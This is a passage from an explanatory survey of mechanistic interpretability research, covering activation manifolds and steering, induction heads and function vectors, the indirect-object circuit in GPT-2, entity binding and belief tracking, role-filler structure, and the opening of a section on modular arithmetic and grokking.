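*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, gives temperature as an example. A feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels may be accurate, but neither shows that the model has a temperature scale. Bhalla and colleagues think that splitting a curve among separate features also helps explain why two training runs can produce different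 features, and why turning up a single feature, which pushes the activation off the curve, often steers a model badly.

Haiku's character count, which the model represents as a curve, is a milder case. Autoencoder-like dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, and ten features reconstructed it closely. The features described the curve correctly but in a more complicated way than necessary, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

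Software can sometimes identify which features belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This correctly grouped the features for colours, days and temperature, whereas comparing the features' directions did not. Without labels, the method recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias in Llama, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The team regards the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

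Steering has a similar problem. The usual method adds a fixed vector to the activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared such lines with paths along a curve fitted through the average activation for each answer. It measured how far Llama 3.1 8B's output probabilities at 50 points on each path were from those the model produces without intervention. The table gives the cumulative distance, so lower is better.

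| Concept | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Steering along the curve moved the probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path also leads the model to predict words that aren't days. *Curveball Steering* (2026) likewise found that the best steering direction differs between regions of activation space.

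Some of the advantage in the table comes from how Wurgaft and colleagues drew the curve. It runs through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a path along it is bound to pass through states that produce those answers. This objection applies less to their reverse test, in which they chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to stay on the curve. For days, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

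Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also saw fairly smooth changes there. But when they steered around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Smooth transitions from steering near the output are therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between one day and the next.

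## How do models copy patterns and pick up a task from the prompt?

The weekday circle represents something a model learned in training, but models can also use patterns that occur only in the prompt, such as a repeated invented name or a rule demonstrated by a few examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it happens without any change to the weights. The best-understood mechanism behind it is the induction circuit, the pair of attention heads that continued "Mr D" with "urs" in the Dursley example. Researchers disagree about how much of in-context learning this circuit explains.

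### One head's output in another head's keys

A shorter text, "Mr Dursley met Mr D", has seven tokens: "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", "met", "Mr" and "D". The circuit should again predict "urs".

The early head, called a previous-token head, marks each token with the one before it. At position 3 the residual stream becomes

h₃ = e(urs) + P e(D)

Here e(x) is the embedding of token x, and P is the head's matrix W_O W_V. P writes to different directions than the ones that hold the token itself, so "came after D" stays distinct from "is D".

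The later head, called an induction head, compares the final "D" with these marks. Ignoring smaller terms, its attention score for position s is

score(7, s) = (W_Q e(D)) · (W_K P e(xₛ₋₁))

where xₛ₋₁ is the token just before position s. The score is high wherever that token matches the current one, which here is only position 3. If the score is 8 there and 0 at the other six positions, softmax gives position 3 a weight of e⁸/(e⁸ + 6), or 99.8 percent.

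W_V reads the token "urs" itself from position 3, not the mark, and W_O writes a vector that raises the logit for "urs". Researchers call the link between the two heads K-composition because the early head's output enters the induction head through its keys. A one-layer model can't do this because its keys contain nothing about neighbouring tokens.

In small models without MLP blocks, people can check this account against the weights. Multiplying the two heads' matrices together gives a table of how strongly each pair of tokens matches. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) takes positive eigenvalues in this table as the sign of a working match, since they roughly mean that tokens match themselves.

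GPT-2 seems to have another way of doing the same job. An earlier head finds the previous "D" and copies its position, 2, to the final token. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one and matches position 3. The two algorithms make the same prediction, so we can't distinguish them from behaviour alone.

For larger models, Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour. They give the model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that learned associations between words can't explain the result. An induction head must attend to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence, and must raise that token's logit. Software usually measures only the attention, and the average is called the prefix-matching score.

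### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, as a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

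Individual predictions also changed as we would expect if the models were copying. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To go beyond a coincidence in timing, the team changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key from the previous position:

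k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. This removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, and models with more layers showed it earlier.

The strongest evidence came from removing (ablating) the induction heads. In small attention-only models, this eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. It also caused a large drop in small models with MLP blocks, but part of that drop might come from the heads' effect on the MLP blocks.

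The team had no ablations for its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so it relied mainly on the timing, sometimes with only 15 snapshots of training. It also suggested a rival explanation, that models might learn at this point to chain heads together in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once.

Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than literal copying. One attended to the matching words in a translation of the current sentence. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one. These heads made it plausible that induction could explain more abstract learning, but they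 were selected examples.

Induction heads form at different points in training in different models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found at least three strong induction heads in Pythia 1B after about 6 billion training tokens, but only after 20 and 23 billion in two OLMo models.

Copying also involves more than one pair of heads. In the two-layer model studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), three previous-token heads fed the induction heads, and several heads could do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that five recognised induction heads accounted for 60.8 percent of a model's gain from copying. Ablating the larger group that includes them removed nearly all of that gain, although ablating any one of the other members had little effect.

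MLP blocks may also contribute to copying. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), ablating the top induction head clearly reduced copying in three of eight small models but had weak effects in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer reduced copying as much or more. But ablating a whole MLP block removes much more of the model than ablating one head, so this comparison doesn't show that the block carries out the copying.

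### A task as a vector

"In-context learning" can mean better predictions late in a text, but many people use it more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which a model performs a task after seeing a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Literal induction fails here. The current token is the colon, so an induction head would attend to "Athens" and "Beijing", which followed earlier colons. It cannot copy "Cairo", because that word appears nowhere in the prompt.

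In 2023 two groups found that a model's activations contain a compact representation of the task itself. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted it from attention heads:

1. They ran the model on many prompts with examples of one task, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task.
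3. They patched one head's average output into these prompts at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They chose the heads with the largest effects across all tasks and added up their average outputs for the task in question.

The result is a function vector:

v = Σₐ āₐ, for each chosen head a

where āₐ is the head's average output on that task. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, ten were enough. The researchers then added v to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples.

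| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When given "When I think of the word "x", it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym 0.3 percent of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7 percent of the time with it. The effect fell sharply when the researchers added vectors in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to process them further. Function vectors often encode which words are possible answers, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone couldn't reproduce their effect.

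Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023) used the whole residual vector instead of a sum of head outputs. Their prompts looked like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", with "Yellow" as the answer. They replaced "Corn" with a different word, "Plum", so that the vector would contain no information about "Corn", and saved the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and overwrote the arrow's vector with the saved one. Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy of normal few-shot prompting. Without the saved vector, models kept only 10 to 20 percent.

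In a harder test, the examples in the prompt demonstrated one task, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, while the inserted vector came from another, such as capitalising the letter. LLMs performed the vector's task in 77 to 95 percent of cases across three pairs of tasks. The vector can therefore override the examples even when the model can still attend to them.

### Induction heads against function-vector heads

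Causal evidence now supported both mechanisms. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by its prefix-matching score and by its function-vector score, which measures the effect in step 3 above. The top 2 percent in each ranking had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by only 5 to 15 percent in the others. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by prefix-matching score.

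This correlation affects how ablation results should be read. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the test but kept any head in the top 2 percent for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

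The test somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers picked them for their effect on few-shot answers but picked induction heads for how they attend to random text. But they used separate tasks to pick the heads and to test the ablations.

The result reversed under Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though less clearly in larger models. The original claim about predicting later tokens therefore mostly held, but its extension to few-shot learning did not. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models, although the two with unusual architectures relied more on induction heads than the standard one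 did.

Induction might still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads, and speculated that learning to copy helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

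In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-scale model so that training rarely rewarded copying. They left a token out of the training loss whenever it had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the text, which excluded 31.7 percent of tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for a normally trained model. Excluding the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference (93.5 percent).

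The model still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy. On 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the normal model. On prompts where no other example happened to include the right answer, the model that had learned to copy less scored 22.1 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for the normal model. This kind of few-shot learning therefore doesn't require many induction heads to appear abruptly. But the experiment doesn't show that models can learn this way without any induction, because one head still reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent.

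### Copying labels and meanings

In few-shot tasks, induction heads may help a model identify the kind of answer needed rather than the answer itself. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each followed by "Sentiment:" and then "positive" or "negative". At the final colon, an induction head attends to both labels because both followed earlier colons. Its output can signal to later layers that the answer should be a sentiment label, without indicating which label is right.

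Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found evidence for this division. They scored each head on recognising labels, by how much of its output lay in the space spanned by the labels, and on choosing between them, by how well it favoured the right label over the others. In Llama3-8B, the top 10 percent of induction heads ranked on average near the top 20 percent for recognising labels, but only near the top 50 percent for choosing between them.

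Other heads copy whole words or names. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads from concept induction heads. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window", the next token, while concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where the model has information about the whole word.

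Ablating concept heads in Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms but left literal copying intact. Ablating token heads destroyed its ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would normally have repeated word for word. This is more informative than a drop in accuracy, because it is the kind of error we would expect if token heads copy exact words and concept heads copy meaning. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

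### A map of a grid, or a by-product of copying?

Induction circuits can also produce activations that look like a more sophisticated representation. In 2025 Park and colleagues placed 16 words on a 4×4 grid and gave models long random walks across it, containing sequences such as "apple bird milk sand". The models learned to predict neighbouring words, and the average activations for each word came to form a grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the models reorganised their representations to perform the task.

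Arditi proposed a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Every word that has followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so copying any of those words gives a legal move. After a long walk, Llama-3.1-8B put about 90 percent of its probability on legal moves. Removing the top 32 induction heads lowered this to about 40 percent, and removing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered it to 30 percent. Removing 32 random heads left it at about 85 percent.

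The grid shape survived the loss of the induction heads but not of the previous-token heads, which mix each word's vector with that of a neighbour. To see whether mixing was enough, Arditi gave each word i a random vector eᵢ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ eⱼ, summed over the nᵢ neighbours j of word i

One such step turned a shapeless cloud into a recognisable grid. The model's grid could therefore be a by-product of copying. This explanation doesn't account for why the model's grid becomes clear only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads work from the start.

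Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave a model walks that mixed two graphs. The model represented both graphs at once in perpendicular subspaces, which is hard to explain by copying alone. Patching late layers transferred the preference for one graph almost completely, but late activations may already contain the result of copying. Their steering experiment is better evidence against copying alone, because adding a direction for one graph moved predictions towards that graph, while control directions of the same size did not. They favour the explanation that induction and some inference about the graph's structure work in parallel.

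### From a readable algorithm to a measured effect

In a small attention-only transformer, a person can read the matching and copying steps behind literal copying from the weights, and predict what the circuit will do with tokens it has never seen together. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also explained how a simplified version of this circuit forms, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that three of these account for the induction head's emergence. The same idea correctly predicts much of the copying in larger models, but Olsson and colleagues could not reverse engineer the heads that match abstract patterns through MLP blocks.

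Researchers partly understand how function vectors form. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced five tasks in Gemma-2 2B and found that lower layers build a representation of each example and higher layers combine these representations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) approximates the combination as a weighted sum of one vector per example, with weights from the heads' attention. Clearer examples get more weight. If the task is forming plurals, "cat → cats" should therefore count for more than "sheep → sheep", which could equally be an example of copying.

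Researchers still know little about how later layers use the finished vector. They can extract a vector for capital cities, add it after "Egypt" and measure how often the model outputs "Cairo", but none of these studies identifies the steps in between. Hendel and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not explained how a model forms a task vector or how it applies one. The weighted sum partly explains how the vector forms, but not how the model applies it.

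## How do models keep track of who is who in a text?

An induction head copies whatever followed an earlier match, but that isn't enough when a text names two people and only one fits. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary", even though "John" has appeared twice and more recently. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for it, which is one of the most studied circuits in any language model.

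The circuit is meant to explain only the choice between the two names. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other 99.3 percent of the time, but gave it an average probability of 49 percent. A model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank another word, such as "the", above both. This probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent for the same model.

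### The indirect-object circuit, from input to output

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. They traced this algorithm backwards from the logits with path patching, but it is easier to follow forwards from the input.

**Duplicate-token heads (3).** At the second "John", these heads attend to the first "John" and write down where it is.

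Two **previous-token heads** and four **induction heads** provide the same information by another route. The previous-token heads mark "went" as the word that came after "John", and the induction heads at the second "John" find that mark. In ordinary copying, the induction heads' output would promote "went". Here, later heads use it as a signal that "John" is repeated and of where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output can be used this way.

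Four **S-inhibition heads** (the S stands for the subject, "John") work at the final token, "to", where they put an average of 51 percent of their attention on the second "John". They pick up the information that the name is repeated and add it to the name movers' queries, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John".

The three **name mover heads** attend from the word "to" back to the earlier names and copy the names they attend to. With "John" suppressed, 59 percent of their attention goes to "Mary". To check the copying, the researchers multiplied the vectors at various names by each head's W_O W_V matrix and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

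The two **negative name mover heads** also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's prediction less confident, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong.

**Backup name movers (8).** These contribute little until the regular name movers are gone.

The 26 heads kept 87 percent of the full model's average logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and three heads with blurry attention patterns, had a gap of only 0.1. But it behaved much less like the full model when the researchers removed parts from both, so it was a worse account of the mechanism.

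### A name and a place

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, John, or which position to avoid, the place where John first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name but puts its first occurrence where "Mary" stood in the original. The table gives the logit difference after each replacement, and a positive value means the model favours the right name.

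| Information about the repeated name | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random other name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The six values come close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1 for the right name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the reversed name. Position therefore has more than twice as much effect as the name. Lengthening the opening of the sentence but keeping the two occurrences of "John" the same distance apart made almost no difference (3.57 against 3.56), so the pointer probably encodes a distance rather than an absolute position.

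### Backup heads and other loose ends

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads made up for nearly all of the loss, an effect interpretability researchers call self-repair. Some of it came from heads that had helped only slightly before and now became the main contributors. The negative heads also lowered the right answer's score by less, and one of them began to raise it.

The eight backup heads are the heads outside every other class whose effect exceeded 2 percent after the removal, so their number depends on that cut-off. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favors the first "John" and one attends to the second "John".

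It is unclear why the backup heads take over. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause. This training technique randomly switches off parts of a network, so a model with spare parts would perform better during training. They did not test this guess or explain how the backup heads come to change their behaviour.

The account doesn't explain what the MLP blocks do either. Removing any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them at once gave a logit difference of −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The account also doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

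If the circuit finds the subject by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John hands something over. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of "John" in the same place lowered the rate to 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not in itself cause the errors. This is decent evidence for the circuit, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without it. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", a behavior their analysis had not covered.

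Generalising from one family of sentences is risky. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that circuits for one version of the IOI task often fail on prompts from another. A brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, also found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attend to the two names.

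### Labels that tie a person to a fact

A model only has to notice a repeated name to solve IOI, but most texts require more. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short passages that put Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked the model which city Bob lives in. The model has to link Bob to Thailand, a pairing it can't have learned in training. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

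Their hypothesis is that the model attaches a label, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. In the activations, the label is a vector added to the one for the word:

person: f_E(e) + b_E(k)
country: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here e is the person, a is the country, and k is the pair's number. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country that has the same label as Bob.

If this is right, swapping the labels should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second country labels by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to the vectors at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand" in LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to between 0 and 3 percent. Swapping the people's labels instead had the same effect. Swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 97 percent,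 as expected if the two swaps cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels are not simply token positions. When the researchers changed the position information so that the two people appeared to have traded places, the answers hardly changed. Labels from one task can also work in another. In passages about three people, labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 percent for the task's own labels and 31 percent for random vectors. Labels from a task with short biographies gave 47 percent.

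The effect grew with model size in both families tested, Pythia and LLaMA. This is mildly encouraging for interpretability, since people often expect larger models to be messier. But Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task where the model binds the facts in some other way. They found that two labels work only if they are far enough apart. When they moved one label close to the other, accuracy dropped to about 50 percent, no better than guessing between two countries. This matters for longer lists, where a model needs many labels.

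### Looking back for what a character believes

The task becomes harder when characters know different things. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories about characters filling opaque containers. For example, Bob fills one with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. They asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct what one character believes a container holds. If Bob and Carla can't see each other, the right answer for what Bob believes Carla's container holds is "unknown".

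In the proposed mechanism, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. For a question about Carla and her own container, it then works as follows:

1. At the word "coffee", the model stores the labels of Carla and her container, both "second", next to the drink's own label, also "second".
2. The question brings the labels of Carla and her container to the final token. Attention matches them to the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink".
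3. In later layers, attention matches "second drink" to the word "coffee" and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each round of matching and retrieving a lookback. The model puts one copy of a label (the address) beside information it may need later, and another copy (the pointer) at the token that will need that information. The pointer supplies the attention query and the address supplies the key. The process is similar to following a pointer in a computer's memory.

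The best evidence comes from a swap between two stories. In the original, Carla comes second and the answer is "coffee". In the other, Carla comes first and the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the final token's vector from the other story into the original, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector held the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original but the right answer to neither story. At those layers the vector must have held something like "first drink", since it's hard to think of another explanation that predicts "beer".

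Some stories state that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so the model needs to give Bob her knowledge. Prakash and colleagues tried to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink by patching in activations from a story with such a statement. Patching the statement alone worked between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only patching both together worked. A lookback would produce this pattern, because changing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched. The model may be retrieving the observed character's label in this step, but stories with two characters aren't enough to confirm that.

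The experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes. The stories also had only two of each kind of thing, so the labels "first" and "second" were enough to tell them apart.

### Three ways to find the right item in a list

Labels based on order become less reliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups of words. They designed pairs of prompts to distinguish three ways of retrieving an item, and found that models combine all three.

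The original prompt might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The other prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The researchers copied the final token's vector from the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the vector contains:

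- "jam", if it contains a position, since Ann was second in the other prompt and "jam" is second here (the positional mechanism)
- "ale", if it contains the name "Ann", since Ann loves ale here (the lexical mechanism)
- "pie", if it contains a pointer to the word "pie" itself (the reflexive mechanism)

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because attention only reaches backwards. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve "Tim", which came before "tea" in the text. It couldn't have stored "tea" at "Tim" as an address, so it needs some other pointer to "Tim".

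A vector that already contained the answer would also produce "pie". To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an answer, such as "cod", that appeared nowhere in the original prompt. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model say "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did make it say "cod", so the model could give an answer from outside the prompt.

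In Gemma-2-2B, position almost entirely determined the answer near the start and end of a 20-group list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers were close to the right position, so the positional signal seemed to give an approximate location. The lexical and reflexive signals were much more precise, each favouring a single item.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a formula for the score of item i:

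Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

N is a bell curve centred on the position i_P, and its width σ changes along the list. Each bracket equals 1 for the item that its signal, lexical or reflexive, picks out and 0 for all others. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with that item's position. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version that used only position, and treated it as pointing to exactly one item, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

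The 0.95 is for probabilities averaged over 150 patched runs at a time, so it describes the model's typical behaviour better than it describes any single answer. The researchers also fitted the formula's weights to the same model and task, though they tested it on combinations of positions left out of the fitting.

The results don't contradict the earlier studies. Lists of two or three pairs have hardly any middle, so order is enough to tell the pairs apart. "Position" here also means a group's place in the list, not a token's location in the text, which Feng and Steinhardt found to matter little.

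Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups weakened the lexical signal and further blurred the positional one. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be one cause of language models' well-known tendency to miss information in the middle of a long text.

### Words bound to roles

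Feng and Steinhardt's labels can be added to words because each word has its own vector at its own token. But if a model had to store a whole sentence in a single vector and did so by adding up the words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that one of them, Paul Smolensky, had proposed for neural networks decades earlier. It describes a sentence as a set of fillers (the words) in roles (such as subject or object), and multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector before adding:

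W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers. Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). If we leave out the verb and add the grids for the two nouns, "cats chase dogs" gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). W and b then turn the grid into a vector of the right size.

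In their method, DISCOVER, researchers first choose a set of roles. Training then finds the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that best reproduce a model's activations. McCoy and colleagues tested the result on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by replacing its activations with those calculated from the formula, at every layer and for every token that varied between prompts. They did this on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. With roles designed for each task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

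The researchers also used the formula to edit one part of a sentence. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and on average 90.3 percent worked. Moving an adjective this way worked 98 percent of the time when the task was to change a sentence's tense. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89 percent of the time, and moving a letter from one Python list to another worked 95 percent of the time.

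Such edits might only be changing word order. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian"

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth, but the grammatical roles are different. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. Each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. For some sentences with relative clauses, however, mismatched edits worked as much as 61 percent of the time.

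The formula could still amount to a lookup table with a separate entry for every pair of word and role. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of DISCOVER's training and tested it on sentences that contained them. It did much better than a lookup table could in five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic.

The edits also suggest where GPT-OSS keeps this information. The researchers could usually change which word fills a role by editing only the vector at that word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors at later tokens. The model therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself, and the structure of the sentence across many tokens.

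The fit is close but not exact. In a separate test, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct whole sentences from GPT-OSS's vector at the full stop. It reconstructed 71 percent of sentences exactly from the model's own vectors and 96 percent from DISCOVER's imitations of those vectors. They conclude that the model represents the structure with some noise, and that the formula removes the noise. Roles based on word order also fit the vectors at the full stop better than grammatical roles did.

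A set of roles can work even if the model doesn't use exactly those roles, because a more detailed set can always reproduce a simpler one. DISCOVER may therefore describe distinctions that GPT-OSS doesn't make. People also had to supply the roles, which they could do because they had written the templates for the prompts. Nobody has a list of roles for ordinary text. Wang and colleagues could name the heads that carry "Mary" to the output, but McCoy and colleagues leave open how GPT-OSS builds its role-and-filler vectors and how later layers read them.

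## How do models do arithmetic?

Arithmetic is easier to study than ordinary sentences because researchers can check an explanation against every possible input. The simplest case is a tiny transformer that does only modular addition, where numbers wrap around after a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model quickly memorised those pairs but got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

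### Addition as rotation

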